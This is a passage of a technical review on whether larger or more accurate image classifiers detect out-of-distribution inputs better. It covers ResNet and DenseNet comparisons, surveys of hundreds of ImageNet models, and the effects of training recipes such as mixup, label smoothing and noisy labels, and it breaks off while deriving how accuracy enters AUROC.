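| ResNet-152 | 60.19 | 95.00 | none | k-nearest-neighbour (95.17) |
| DenseNet-121 | 7.98 | 96.15 | energy (94.73), maximum logit (94.67), MSP (94.41), ASH (91.86) | none |
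| DenseNet-169 | 14.14 | 95.94 | ViM (96.26), Mahalanobis (93.40), KL-Matching (91.97), Residual (90.49) | Mahalanobis (96.67), Residual (95.65) |
| DenseNet-201 | 20.01 | 96.06 | none | ViM (97.57), MSP (93.54), ReAct (92.55), ASH (91.89), KL-Matching (89.94) |

For the detectors missing from a column, the best network came from another family. The k-nearest-neighbour score did best on ResNet-50 with near-OOD images and on ResNet-152 with far-OOD images, so the best depth varied even for one detector.

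The DenseNets show a similar split more clearly. On near-OOD images, a DenseNet was the best network for 15 of the 22 detectors. The smallest DenseNet was best for eight of these and the largest for only one. On far-OOD images, a DenseNet was best for 11 detectors, and the largest was best for nine of these. Extra layers may therefore help more with images that look very different from the training classes. But a list of best networks doesn't show how close the others came, and some of these differences may be no larger than the variation between training runs.

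Han and colleagues state that each of the nine networks produced 2,048 features. That would remove the usual difference in feature length between ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, but the parameter count they report for ResNet-18 matches the standard network, which produces 512 features.

### Larger ResNets on ImageNet

Other comparisons on ImageNet favour the larger networks. *MOS* (Huang and Li, 2021) used five pretrained ResNets from the BiT family, which Minderer and colleagues later tested for calibration. The five networks range from about 26 million to about 388 million parameters. In order of size, they have 50 layers at standard width, 101 at standard width, 50 at triple width, 152 at double width, and 101 at triple width.

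Huang and Li froze the pretrained layers and retrained only the final layer. They tested two detectors, MSP and their own method, MOS, on iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures. MOS divides the 1,000 classes into groups and adds an "others" class to each. An image that gets a high probability of "others" in every group is probably OOD. MOS requires a new final layer, so it is not a post-hoc detector.

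Detection improved overall with both methods as the networks grew, and so did accuracy. Huang and Li attribute this to better features rather than to capacity, since they trained only the final layer. But the five networks had learned their features from the same ImageNet images, so the better features presumably came from greater depth and width. The experiment can't show whether the better features improved detection more than accuracy.

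Huang and Li show the results by size only in a chart, but they give figures for the 101-layer network of standard width. Switching the detector from MSP to MOS raised its average AUROC from 79.29% to 90.11%, while its accuracy barely changed, from 75.20% to 75.16%.

*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) gives AUROCs for two depths, averaged over three OOD sets:

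| Detector | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 70.55 | 72.11 | 1.56 |
| Maximum logit | 72.90 | 74.36 | 1.46 |
| MCM | 73.16 | 75.25 | 2.09 |
| LogitGap | 75.16 | 76.93 | 1.77 |

All four detectors gained between 1.5 and 2.1 points from the deeper network. The paper's own score, LogitGap, did almost as well on ResNet-50 as MCM did on ResNet-101. These networks are probably the image networks of CLIP, a model that learns from pairs of images and captions, rather than ordinary classifiers. MCM was designed for CLIP, and CLIP has image networks with these names. If so, they differ from standard ResNets in both design and training data, and standard ResNets may not show the same gains.

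*Distilling the Unknown to Unveil Certainty* (2023) also reports that larger models tend to detect OOD inputs better, based on results for ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and a large vision transformer trained on ImageNet. It attributes this to their greater capacity to learn complex features. However, its method adds a second network with the same architecture as the classifier and trains it to recognise OOD inputs. A larger classifier therefore came with a larger second network, and the gain could have come from either.

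### Different training recipes for the same network

Comparisons of ready-made networks are fair only if the networks share a training recipe, because the recipe can matter more than size. Zhu and colleagues replaced the usual ResNet-50 with one trained by distillation, in which a network learns to imitate another model's outputs. This improved the DER99 of the k-nearest-neighbour score by 26.95 points, about four times what ViM gained from ResNet-101. Strong adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network, worsened the DER99 of MSP on ResNet-50 by 15.32 points.

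In *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Xiong, Xu and Yao (2025) found that later versions of the torchvision networks were more accurate on ID images but much worse at OOD detection. They examined the largest logits of ID and OOD images and traced the decline to the newer training recipes.

Torchvision's developers released newer weights for ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152, but not for ResNet-18 and ResNet-34. Anyone who uses the default weights for all five is therefore comparing two small networks trained with the old recipe to three large ones trained with the new recipe. If the larger networks detect out-of-distribution inputs less well, the difference could come entirely from the recipe. Zhu and colleagues avoided this problem by using torchvision 0.10.0, which predates the newer weights.

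## Accuracy and detection across hundreds of ImageNet classifiers

Many researchers expect a more accurate classifier to be a better detector, largely because accuracy and detection tend to rise together in surveys that compare many ready-made networks. The effect of size is harder to isolate in these surveys because the networks also differ in architecture, training recipe and sometimes training data.

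### Five architectures and two sets of unseen classes

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, measured how closely AUROC follows accuracy. Open-set recognition means classifying images of known classes while rejecting images of new ones, so it is nearly the same task as OOD detection as defined here. For ImageNet, they used ready-made networks from five families: three convolutional (VGG, ResNet and EfficientNet) and two non-convolutional (ViT and MLP-Mixer).

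The unseen classes came from a larger version of ImageNet, with about 11,000 categories arranged in a tree where "elephant" lies below "mammal", which lies below "vertebrate". For each category outside the usual 1,000, Vaze and colleagues added up the steps through the tree to every training class. They used the totals to choose 1,000 "Hard" categories close to the training classes and 1,000 "Easy" ones further away. A ResNet-50 with the maximum logit had an AUROC of 78.7% on the Easy set and 72.8% on the Hard set. The SSB-Hard test set in later benchmarks comes from the Hard set.

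A drawback of this method is that a total over 1,000 classes is a poor measure of how close the nearest one is. A category that looks almost the same as one training class but is far from the rest could end up in the Easy set.

The table gives Pearson correlations between accuracy and AUROC. A Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely points follow a straight line.

| Networks | Unseen classes | Correlation |
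|---|---|---|
| All five families | Easy | 0.63 |
| All five families | Hard | 0.88 |
| ResNets only | Easy | 1.00 |
| ResNets only | Hard | 0.99 |
| Four ResNets trained on CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.97 |

Across families, accuracy accounts for about 77% of the variance in AUROC on the Hard set (0.88 squared) but only 40% on the Easy set. Within the ResNets the fit is almost perfect, but accuracy usually rises with model size in this family, as it did in Roady and colleagues' experiment, so the fit can't show whether accuracy or size matters. A correlation also doesn't measure how much AUROC rises with accuracy. It would be 1.00 whether AUROC rose by a tenth of a point or by two points for each point of accuracy.

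Correlations from so few networks are also imprecise. With four networks, the usual 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.97 runs from about 0.13 to almost 1.

Vaze and colleagues found another high correlation between accuracy and detection, 0.95, when they trained one small VGG-style network in three ways on several small datasets. That figure combines results from datasets that differ in difficulty. Handwritten digits are easy to classify and easy to tell from unseen digits, while the small photographs of TinyImageNet are hard in both respects. These differences could produce a high correlation even if accuracy made no difference to detection within any one dataset.

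### Why accuracy might help

Vaze and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that a classifier with lower test error should be better calibrated, and so less confident about unfamiliar images. This is not very convincing, because Guo and colleagues found that calibration got worse while accuracy improved, and calibration concerns only images of the known classes.

The second explanation concerns the length of the feature vector h. If the final layer has no offsets, the training loss −log p for an image of class c becomes

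loss = −w_c·h + log Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·h)

Suppose there are two classes, with a logit of 2 for the correct class and 0 for the other. The loss is 0.13, and doubling the length of the feature vector h reduces it to 0.02. If the logits are swapped, the loss is 2.13, and doubling h increases it to 4.02. Training therefore lengthens the features of images the network classifies correctly and limits the length of those that are difficult to classify. Vaze and colleagues observed that features grew much longer for known classes than for unknown ones during training. A stronger classifier should widen this gap, which would help the maximum logit score. This explanation does not show why accuracy would help the k-nearest-neighbour score, which scales every feature vector to length one.

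Vaze and colleagues also improved the accuracy of the small VGG-style network without making it larger. They trained it on 20 classes of TinyImageNet and used the maximum logit to detect images from the other 180. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the row above, except where it replaces them.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 passes through the data, random crops | 64.3 | 69.6 |
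| 200 passes, smoother learning-rate schedule | 77.7 | 74.8 |
| Stronger data augmentation | 79.8 | 76.6 |
| 600 passes | 82.5 | 78.2 |
| Gradual start to the learning rate | 82.5 | 78.4 |
| Label smoothing | 84.2 | 83.0 |

Better training alone added more than 13 points of AUROC, but the gain per point of accuracy varied widely. The change in the second row added 13.4 points of accuracy and 5.2 of AUROC. Label smoothing, which moves some of the target probability from the correct class to the others, added 1.7 points of accuracy and 4.6 of AUROC, so it may have improved detection in some way other than by raising accuracy.

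### Testing 525 classifiers on classes chosen for each

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, compared 525 ready-made classifiers, mainly using MSP. They avoided a fixed set of unseen classes because such a set can be unfair to particular networks. Their example is ImageNet-O, which was built from images that a ResNet-50 had trouble detecting. All the other networks did better on it than ResNet-50, so comparing network sizes on ImageNet-O would make ResNet-50 look worse than it is.

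Galil and colleagues therefore chose the OOD classes separately for each network. They started from ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 classes, and removed the 1,000 training classes. They also removed broader and narrower versions of those classes, and objects that usually appear with them, such as a pool table with a pool ball. They took 200 images from each remaining class, using 150 to estimate the class's difficulty and 50 for the test.

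The difficulty, or severity, of a class is the average score the network gives to its 150 images. A high average means the network is confident about images it has no correct label for. Galil and colleagues sorted the classes by severity and formed every group of 1,000 neighbouring classes. They picked 11 of these groups at equal intervals, from level 0 (the easiest) through level 5 (the median) to level 10 (the hardest). Some classes were hard for nearly every network. All 525 networks labelled more than half of the photographs of viceroy butterflies as monarchs, a very similar species that is among the training classes.

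Choosing classes this way means that two networks are tested on different images. Galil and colleagues argue that the networks can still be compared at level 10, which uses each network's hardest classes. If network A does better on its own hardest classes than network B does on B's, then A should also beat B on B's hardest classes, because A should do at least as well on those as on its own.

The argument depends on the classes with the highest average scores also giving the lowest AUROC, which isn't always the case. If every ID image scores 0.80, a group of OOD images that all score 0.75 gives an AUROC of 100%. A group in which half score 0.90 and half score 0.50 has a lower average, 0.70, but gives an AUROC of only 50%. Even where the assumption holds, B might still beat A on A's hardest classes. The argument also doesn't extend to the middle levels.

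Accuracy was the best single predictor of detection performance. Galil and colleagues found a correlation of 0.65 between accuracy and AUROC averaged over the levels, using Spearman correlation, which compares rankings instead of values. When they were calculated separately for each of levels 0 to 8, the correlations ranged from 0.60 to 0.73, and they were weaker for the two hardest levels. The length of the feature vector was only weakly related to AUROC, so the longer feature vectors of larger networks probably don't explain much of the difference in AUROC between networks.

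Among the most accurate fifth of the networks, the correlation between accuracy and detection fell to between 0.34 and 0.43. Some fall is to be expected, since these networks differ less in accuracy. But detection correlated more strongly with how well the score separated a network's correct predictions from its mistakes on ID images, at 0.54–0.77 compared with 0.4–0.5 among all networks. An engineer choosing between highly accurate networks would therefore learn more about detection from this separation than from accuracy.

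These results might look different with another detector. Replacing MSP with the maximum logit made detection worse for most of the networks but much better for some vision transformers. ODIN also greatly improved detection for some networks and worsened it for others. The ranking of networks also depended on difficulty. The correlation between rankings was 0.99 for levels 4 and 5 but only 0.38 for levels 0 and 10.

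### Parameter count and the effect of pooling families

Galil and colleagues also compared AUROC at level 5 with the number of parameters. The table gives the Spearman correlations.

| Networks | Correlation with parameter count |
|---|---|
| All networks together | 0.45 |
| Swin | 0.94 |
| ViT | 0.91 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 0.89 |
| ResNet | 0.79 |
| EfficientNet | 0.47 |
| Res2Net | −0.85 |
| Twins | −0.94 |
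| NesT | −1.00 |

Larger ResNets therefore tended to detect unseen classes better. But the opposite was true of Res2Net, which changes the standard residual block so that groups of channels pass through convolutions one after another. Many of the families have few members, and Galil and colleagues warn against drawing specific conclusions from them. In a family of three networks, for example, a perfect reverse ordering would occur by chance one time in six.

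The correlation across all the networks is 0.45, but this describes almost none of the families well. Pooling the networks mixes the effect of size within each family with differences between families, which may come from architecture, training data or training recipe. This can create a trend that no family shows, or hide one that they all share. The invented figures below illustrate both cases.

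| Network | Accuracy (%) | AUROC, first case (%) | AUROC, second case (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family A, small | 70 | 76 | 79 |
| Family A, medium | 72 | 75 | 80 |
| Family A, large | 74 | 74 | 81 |
| Family B, small | 80 | 84 | 78.5 |
| Family B, medium | 82 | 83 | 79.5 |
| Family B, large | 84 | 82 | 80.5 |

In the first case, detection gets worse in both families as networks become larger and more accurate, so the Pearson correlation between accuracy and detection is −1 within each family. Across all six networks it is +0.87, because family B is better than family A at both, perhaps because its developers had more training data. An engineer who relied on the pooled correlation might replace family A's small network with its large one, and would lose two points of AUROC.

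In the second case, AUROC rises with size and accuracy in both families, and the correlation within each is +1. The pooled correlation is only 0.02 because family B is much more accurate but, for some other reason, slightly worse at detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

The pooled figure also depends on which networks are included. Software libraries offer many versions of some architectures and few of others, and a family with forty networks influences the result far more than one with four. The same problems apply to the trend between accuracy and detection that Zhu and colleagues saw in 45 networks.

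Comparing networks within one family removes differences in architecture but not necessarily in training. Galil and colleagues found that some vision transformers detected out-of-distribution inputs better than any other networks, even among networks of similar size. Vision transformers trained with other recipes did not have this advantage, although some of those recipes used a similar amount of data. If developers train their largest networks with their best recipes, a correlation between size and detection may partly reflect the recipe.

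Krumpl and colleagues similarly object that architecture, capacity and training data vary together in these surveys, so they compared 56 ResNet-50s, all trained on ImageNet.

### More accurate networks that detect no better

In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark of about 40 detection methods, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found that neither of two transformers, a ViT and a Swin, had a clear advantage over a ResNet-50 in detection. They had expected the transformers to detect better because they are more accurate. On ImageNet, accuracy was 76.18% for the ResNet-50, 81.14% for the ViT and 81.59% for the Swin. The Swin has about as many parameters as the ResNet-50, and the ViT has over three times as many.

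The result depended heavily on the detector. ASH and ReAct were the two best detectors on ResNet-50, with far-OOD AUROCs of 95.74% and 93.67%, but both did much worse on the transformers. RMDS, a variant of Mahalanobis distance, worked much better on the transformers than on ResNet-50. Zhang and colleagues suspect that most post-hoc detectors suit convolutional networks because researchers developed them on such networks. On this view, the transformers' features could be at least as useful for detection as those of convolutional networks, but the available scores don't use them well.

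The training recipe is another possible reason. Zhang and colleagues took all three networks from torchvision, whose developers trained the transformers with strong augmentation. This included mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. The ResNet-50's accuracy matches that of torchvision's older weights, which were trained with a simpler recipe.

Mixup can do considerable harm to detection, as Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) found in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in several ways and averaged AUROC over six OOD sets:

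| Training method | Accuracy (%) | MSP (%) | Maximum logit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.45 | 93.41 | 94.38 |
| Mixup | 95.81 | 87.82 | 86.57 |
| ARPL+CS | 91.02 | 93.07 | 95.05 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.16 | 98.57 | 98.58 |

For each class, ARPL+CS learns a point in feature space that represents everything outside that class. It also adds artificial images that are hard to classify. Outlier exposure trains the network to give every class the same probability on real images of things outside those classes. Mixup gave the most accurate network and the worst detection.

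Wang, Vaze and Han state that detection rises with accuracy on small datasets but falls with it on large ones. This is often cited against the idea that accuracy helps detection, but the table doesn't fit even the first half of the statement well, since outlier exposure lowered accuracy and improved detection. The paper also compares training methods and scores, using ResNet-18 on the small datasets and ResNet-50 on the large ones. It is therefore good evidence that accuracy can be misleading when training methods differ, but not that a larger ResNet with higher accuracy would detect less well.

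### Pretraining on a larger collection

Some of the highest AUROCs come from large networks pretrained on more data. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) continued training networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k on CIFAR-100, then used CIFAR-10 as the OOD set. The first two networks in the table are ResNets from the BiT family.

| Network | Accuracy (%) | Mahalanobis (%) | MSP (%) |
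|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, 50 layers, standard width | 87.01 | 81.71 | 81.15 |
| BiT, 101 layers, triple width | 91.55 | 90.10 | 83.69 |
| MLP-Mixer | 90.40 | 95.31 | 90.22 |
| ViT | 90.95 | 95.53 | 91.89 |
| ViT, training stopped early | 88.71 | 93.05 | 88.82 |
| ViT, pretrained without labels | 88.95 | 88.78 | 81.25 |

The ViT improved on the best earlier AUROC for this test, about 85%, by more than ten points. Its size does not seem to explain the gain, because the larger BiT network has more than four times as many parameters and about the same accuracy, but its AUROC is 5.4 points lower with Mahalanobis distance and 8.2 points lower with MSP.

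Pretraining also means that the amount of training data is no longer fixed. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images, whereas ImageNet-21k has about 14 million. ImageNet-21k also includes frogs, horses and trucks, which are classes in CIFAR-10, so the network has already learned features for classes it later has to recognise as unfamiliar. Vaze and colleagues give the same warning about their own ViT, which was pretrained on categories from the "unseen" sets and detected out-of-distribution inputs better than its accuracy would predict. Large networks may also need a large collection to make use of their capacity, so a gain from size after pretraining might disappear in networks trained only on CIFAR-100.

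The last two rows of the table show how much the type of pretraining matters. The two ViTs have the same architecture and nearly the same accuracy, and both were trained on ImageNet-21k, according to Fort and colleagues. The one pretrained with labels had a higher AUROC by 4.3 points with Mahalanobis distance and 7.6 points with MSP, a difference that neither size nor accuracy can explain.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect on ImageNet. They compared an ordinary ViT with one of the same size from DINOv2, which learns from a large collection of unlabeled images. Although they trained only a linear classifier on top of the DINOv2 features, the DINOv2 model was more accurate and better at detecting both near-OOD and far-OOD images.

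Comparing the two BiT networks comes closest to testing the effect of size, because they share an architecture and a pretraining dataset. On CIFAR-100, the larger network's AUROC was 8.4 points higher with Mahalanobis distance and 2.5 points higher with MSP, and its accuracy was 4.5 points higher. With CIFAR-10 as the training set and CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, its accuracy was 0.1 points lower, and its AUROC was 1.0 point lower with Mahalanobis distance and 0.5 points lower with MSP. The larger network was better at detection only where it was also more accurate, but one pair of networks is not enough to establish whether this holds in general.

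## Changing accuracy while the network stays the same size

If larger networks detect unfamiliar images better only because they are more accurate, then making a network more accurate without enlarging it should improve detection just as much. Krumpl and colleagues compared 56 ResNet-50s that differ in training recipe and accuracy but not in depth or width. Detection improved with accuracy up to the accuracy of the standard recipe, but tended to get worse above it.

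### Fifty-six recipes for one network

Krumpl and colleagues used existing networks, all trained only on ImageNet. One was trained with the original ResNet-50 recipe. Fifteen were trained adversarially, on images whose alterations ranged from none to severe, and another 22 used other kinds of data augmentation. Seven first learned features by contrastive or similar methods, which mostly compare images with one another, and were then given a classification layer. Ten used recent recipes that combine many changes to raise accuracy, and one kept random weights in its spatial filters. Accuracy ranged from 54.55% to 80.92%, and the network trained with the original recipe reached 76.19%.

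They applied 21 post-hoc detectors to eight OOD sets in four categories. The near-OOD and far-OOD sets are the five mentioned earlier. They added an "extreme" category of handwritten digits and small greyscale pictures of clothing, and a "synthetic" category of artificial images that imitate problems such as a failing sensor.

Many detectors have adjustable settings, such as the level at which ReAct clips the features. The usual defaults suit the standard training recipe, so Krumpl and colleagues retuned the settings for each network on held-out ID and OOD images. This makes the comparison between recipes fairer, but an engineer without OOD examples could see larger drops in detection performance after changing the recipe.

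### Detection rises with accuracy, then falls

At accuracies up to that of the standard network, the Spearman correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38. At higher accuracies it was −0.082, and across the whole range it was 0.04. These relationships are weak, with accuracy accounting for about 14% of the variance in AUROC ranks in the lower range (0.38 squared) and less than 1% in the upper range.

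The pattern across networks is clearer than these coefficients suggest. With 56 networks, chance alone would produce a correlation at least as large as 0.04 about three times in four. But Krumpl and colleagues report a p-value far below 0.001, which requires thousands of data points, so they must have counted each network many times, once for each combination of a detector and a set or category of OOD images. Differences between detectors and between OOD sets then add scatter unrelated to accuracy.

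The paper's supplement gives each network's AUROC averaged over all detectors and OOD sets. Ranking the networks by these averages gives a correlation of 0.76 up to the standard network, −0.58 from there on, and 0.01 overall. On average, both the rise and the fall are therefore fairly strong, but they cancel out.

Much of the rise in detection with accuracy comes from adversarial training, which produced 15 of the 29 networks below the standard accuracy. Stronger adversarial alterations lowered both accuracy and detection, down to 54.55% accuracy and an average AUROC of 70.62%. The rank correlation is 0.96 among these 15 networks but only 0.42 among the other 14 and the standard network, and with so few networks the 0.42 could be due to chance. The rise may therefore be an effect of adversarial training more than of accuracy in general.

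Above the standard accuracy, the training recipe affected out-of-distribution detection much more than the resulting accuracy did. The table shows some of the averages Krumpl and colleagues report.

| Recipe | Accuracy (%) | Average AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.19 | 89.07 |
| Supervised contrastive learning | 77.37 | 79.02 |
| A3, from the software library timm | 77.45 | 79.07 |
| AutoAugment | 77.52 | 89.54 |
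| Mixup | 77.55 | 84.13 |
| AugMix | 77.63 | 89.72 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92 | 74.33 |

The five networks between the standard one and TorchVision 2 differ by at most 0.26 points in accuracy but by up to 10.7 points in AUROC. AutoAugment and AugMix, which vary the training images without blending their labels, slightly improved both accuracy and detection. The other three improved accuracy but made detection considerably worse.

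There is only one network per recipe, so small differences may come from the random start. One of the "adversarial" networks was trained with alterations of size zero, which is ordinary training, and its average AUROC was within 0.2 points of the standard network's. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that a ten-point gap comes from the recipe.

### Compressed features and smaller logits

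To find out why some recipes harm detection, Krumpl and colleagues looked more closely at four of the networks, the standard one and those trained with mixup, CutMix and TorchVision 2. CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion to the areas. TorchVision 2, the newer torchvision recipe, combines mixup, CutMix, label smoothing, stronger augmentation and a running average of the weights. The table gives FPR95 (lower is better) with iNaturalist as the OOD set.

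| Recipe | Accuracy (%) | FPR95, maximum logit (%) | FPR95, ReAct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.19 | 30.62 | 16.75 |
| Mixup | 77.55 | 57.70 | 40.46 |
| CutMix | 78.62 | 70.93 | 58.51 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92 | 77.52 | 88.55 |

At each step, accuracy rose and detection got worse. The features also became more compressed. Their total variance and the length of the feature vector h fell with mixup, fell further with CutMix, and fell by far the most with TorchVision 2. With TorchVision 2, the share of features close to zero was more than a hundred times as high as in the standard network. Total variance combines the spread within classes with the distance between them, so these figures don't show whether the class clusters became tighter in the sense of NC1.

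The maximum logits spanned a narrower range, and those of ID and OOD images overlapped more. The ID logits must have shrunk proportionally more than the OOD logits, because scaling all logits equally would have kept the images in the same order and so would not have increased the overlap.

Xiong and colleagues work out this condition. Suppose a recipe lowers the maximum logit of every ID image by a fraction r and that of every OOD image by a smaller fraction q. If the logits are positive, an ID image now ranks above an OOD image only if its original logit was at least

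(1 − q)/(1 − r)

times as large. With r = 0.4 and q = 0.1, this factor is 1.5. An ID image with a logit of 20 and an OOD image with a logit of 15 would end up at 12 and 13.5, in the wrong order. In their measurements on networks trained on 200 ImageNet classes, label smoothing and mixup did lower ID logits by a larger fraction than OOD logits.

The training loss may explain this. Its slope with respect to the logit of class i is pᵢ − tᵢ, where pᵢ is the network's probability for the class and tᵢ is the target. With ordinary labels, the target for the correct class is 1, so training keeps pushing that logit up. Label smoothing with a strength of 0.1 and 1,000 classes lowers the target to 0.9001, and training pushes the logit down once the probability exceeds this. Mixup has a similar effect, because a blend of 70% cat and 30% dog has a target of 0.7 for "cat". Both methods restrain the logit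 most on images that the network would otherwise recognise with high confidence, which are mostly ID images.

Xiong and colleagues also tested each component of the newer torchvision training recipe separately, training a ResNet-18 from scratch each time. With the maximum logit as the score, label smoothing and mixup lowered AUROC considerably. Erasing random parts of the images, applying random colour and shape changes, training for longer, adjusting weight decay and averaging the weights had little effect. With the k-nearest-neighbour score, no component changed AUROC by more than about one point.

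The finding on label smoothing conflicts with Vaze and colleagues' experiment, where label smoothing improved detection by a small VGG-style network using the same detection score. The two experiments differ in architecture, number of classes and OOD images, and it is unclear which difference matters. Label smoothing may not be harmful in every setting.

Xiong and colleagues retrained only the final layer of pretrained torchvision networks, without label smoothing or mixup. Detection improved and accuracy stayed high, although the features had not changed. This further supports the view that much of the damage is in the logits.

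### Detectors that depend on the recipe

In the standard network, OOD images have lower feature values on average than ID images, but the values vary more, so ReAct's clipping removes more from the OOD images. Krumpl and colleagues found that this pattern gradually changed under mixup, CutMix and TorchVision 2, which reduced the difference that clipping relies on. The detection performance of SCALE, a successor to ASH that rescales the features without setting any to zero, also fell steeply as accuracy rose above the standard level.

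Other detectors hardly declined. GEN, which measures how far the class probabilities are from certainty about one class, lost very little in the upper range. GRAM, whose statistics depend less on how large individual features are, also lost very little there. Across recipes, GRAM lost an average of 1.74 points of AUROC relative to its result on the standard network. KL-Matching did not decline at all, though its results were poor on average.

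A detector with a steep decline can still be a good choice overall. When Krumpl and colleagues ranked the 21 detectors on each network, SCALE had the best average rank, 5.15, while GRAM averaged 6.54 with less variation. Researchers developed many of these detectors on networks trained with the standard recipe, and SCALE is a good choice for such networks. GRAM or the k-nearest-neighbour score is safer for a network trained with an unfamiliar recipe.

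Krumpl and colleagues then used an analysis of variance to divide the variation in AUROC among its sources:

| Source of variation | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| OOD category | 34.22 |
| Interaction of network and detector | 21.05 |
| Network (training recipe) | 9.69 |
| Interaction of all three | 8.66 |
| Detector | 7.08 |
| Interaction of detector and OOD category | 5.30 |
| Interaction of network and OOD category | 3.39 |
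| Remainder | 10.62 |

A change of recipe affects some detectors differently from others, and the interaction of network and detector is the part of the variation that results from this. For example, ReAct had a lower FPR95 than the maximum logit on the standard network (16.75% against 30.62%) but a higher one on the TorchVision 2 network (88.55% against 77.52%). This interaction accounts for more of the variation than the network and the detector do separately, so a recipe that is good for the average detector may be bad for the one an engineer uses.

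The exact shares depend on which OOD sets and recipes the comparison includes. Without the near-OOD sets, the OOD category's share fell to about 7% and the interaction's share rose to about a third. A collection with fewer unusual recipes would presumably show a smaller interaction.

As a preliminary check on another architecture, Krumpl and colleagues tested four vision transformers of one size, also trained only on ImageNet. These were more accurate than the ResNets but did not detect OOD images better. The k-nearest-neighbour score and GRAM again performed well, while detectors that reshape the features got much worse. Four networks are too few to show whether detection also rises and then falls as transformers become more accurate.

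### Lowering accuracy with wrong labels

Researchers can also lower accuracy by training on wrong labels. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, did this with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (with 100 classes and with the same images grouped into 20) and a collection of clothing photographs from shopping websites. For each, they had the correct labels and label sets with real errors, such as mistakes made by people paid to label CIFAR images. They also made artificial label sets with the same share of errors.

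This gave 22 sets of labels. They trained three architectures (ResNet-18, an MLP-Mixer and a small transformer) on each set from three random starts, and saved every network twice, at its best validation accuracy and at the end of training. They tested the resulting 396 classifiers with 20 detectors on seven OOD sets, most very different from the training images, and took the median AUROC over the seven.

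The median AUROC across all networks and detectors fell by more than 5% when only 9% of CIFAR-10 labels were wrong. The next table shows AUROCs (in %) for networks trained on CIFAR-10 with human labelling errors. Each figure is the best among the 18 networks trained on that set of labels.

| Detector | No errors | 9% wrong | 17% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 91.34 | 85.19 | 85.13 | 82.48 |
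| Maximum logit | 91.26 | 84.76 | 88.81 | 83.54 |
| k-nearest-neighbour | 93.63 | 90.07 | 87.74 | 86.30 |
| Mahalanobis | 96.07 | 87.93 | 92.37 | 86.74 |
| GRAM | 94.45 | 89.49 | 88.82 | 88.60 |

Two of the detectors did better with 17% of labels wrong than with 9%. Selecting the best of 18 networks favours those that scored well by chance, so differences of a few points between columns mean little. All five detectors clearly did worse with wrong labels than without them.

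Accuracy and detection fell together most consistently for MSP. The link was generally weaker for detectors that use earlier parts of the network, and GRAM lost the least detection for a given loss of accuracy. But GRAM only worked well on ResNet-18 and was often worse than chance on the other two architectures. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues attribute part of the link to misclassified ID images, which many detectors confuse with OOD images.

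Human and purely random errors in the training labels led to similar accuracy at the same error rate, but most detectors did worse after random errors. With 9% of CIFAR-10 labels wrong, for example, the best AUROC with MSP was 85.19% for human errors and 82.41% for random ones. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues suggest that when people confuse particular classes or images, the network can learn to lower its confidence on those and keep it high on the rest, whereas random errors lower its confidence on everything.

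Ben Ammar and colleagues found very low AUROCs with Mahalanobis distance, which may have come from computing the class centres with correct labels after training on wrong ones. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues got better results with the noisy training labels than with correct labels from a validation set, which fits that explanation. However, the CIFAR validation sets had only 1,000 images, and they attribute the difference to the larger amount of training data.

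### Why accuracy alone does not explain the gains from size

A ResNet-50 trained with AugMix and one trained with supervised contrastive learning have almost the same accuracy, but their average AUROCs differ by 10.7 points. If size improved detection only by raising accuracy, these two networks should detect out-of-distribution inputs about equally well. Raising accuracy by changing the training recipe does not reliably improve detection, so a larger network's higher accuracy is not enough to explain its better detection.

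Accuracy may still be part of the explanation. A recipe such as TorchVision 2 changes the training labels as well as the network's accuracy, and the smaller logits may hide a benefit from better features. Enlarging a network under the same recipe leaves the labels unchanged, so the resulting gain in accuracy could help detection more dependably than a gain from mixup or label smoothing. This would be consistent with the near-perfect correlation that Vaze and colleagues found among ResNets.

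The training recipe can affect out-of-distribution detection more than network size does. The four scores compared earlier had AUROCs 1.5 to 2.1 points higher on a ResNet-101 than on a ResNet-50. Xiong and colleagues found that switching ResNet-50 from the old torchvision recipe to the new one raised accuracy by about 4 points but lowered AUROC by about 12.

The 56 ResNet-50s all have the same depth and width, so they cannot show how size affects detection. A ResNet-101 might detect better or worse than a ResNet-50 of equal accuracy, and mixup might harm its detection more or less. Xiong and colleagues also saw detection worsen under the newer recipe in several other families, including MobileNet and Wide ResNet, so the damage is not confined to one size. But those families differ in architecture as well as size, and comparing them does not show whether the damage grows or shrinks as a network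 gets larger.

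## Separating the effect of capacity from accuracy and chance

Enlarging a ResNet usually changes both its accuracy and its detection of out-of-distribution inputs, and two networks with the same architecture can differ in AUROC just because they started from different random weights. Testing whether capacity itself helps detection therefore requires separating its effect from those of accuracy and chance. Part of this separation is arithmetic, because AUROC depends on accuracy through a simple formula.

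### How accuracy enters AUROC

AUROC compares a random ID image with a random OOD image. The network classifies that ID image correctly with probability a, its accuracy, and misclassifies it with probability 1 − a. Averaging over the two cases gives

AUROC = a × A_correct + (1 − a) × A_incorrect

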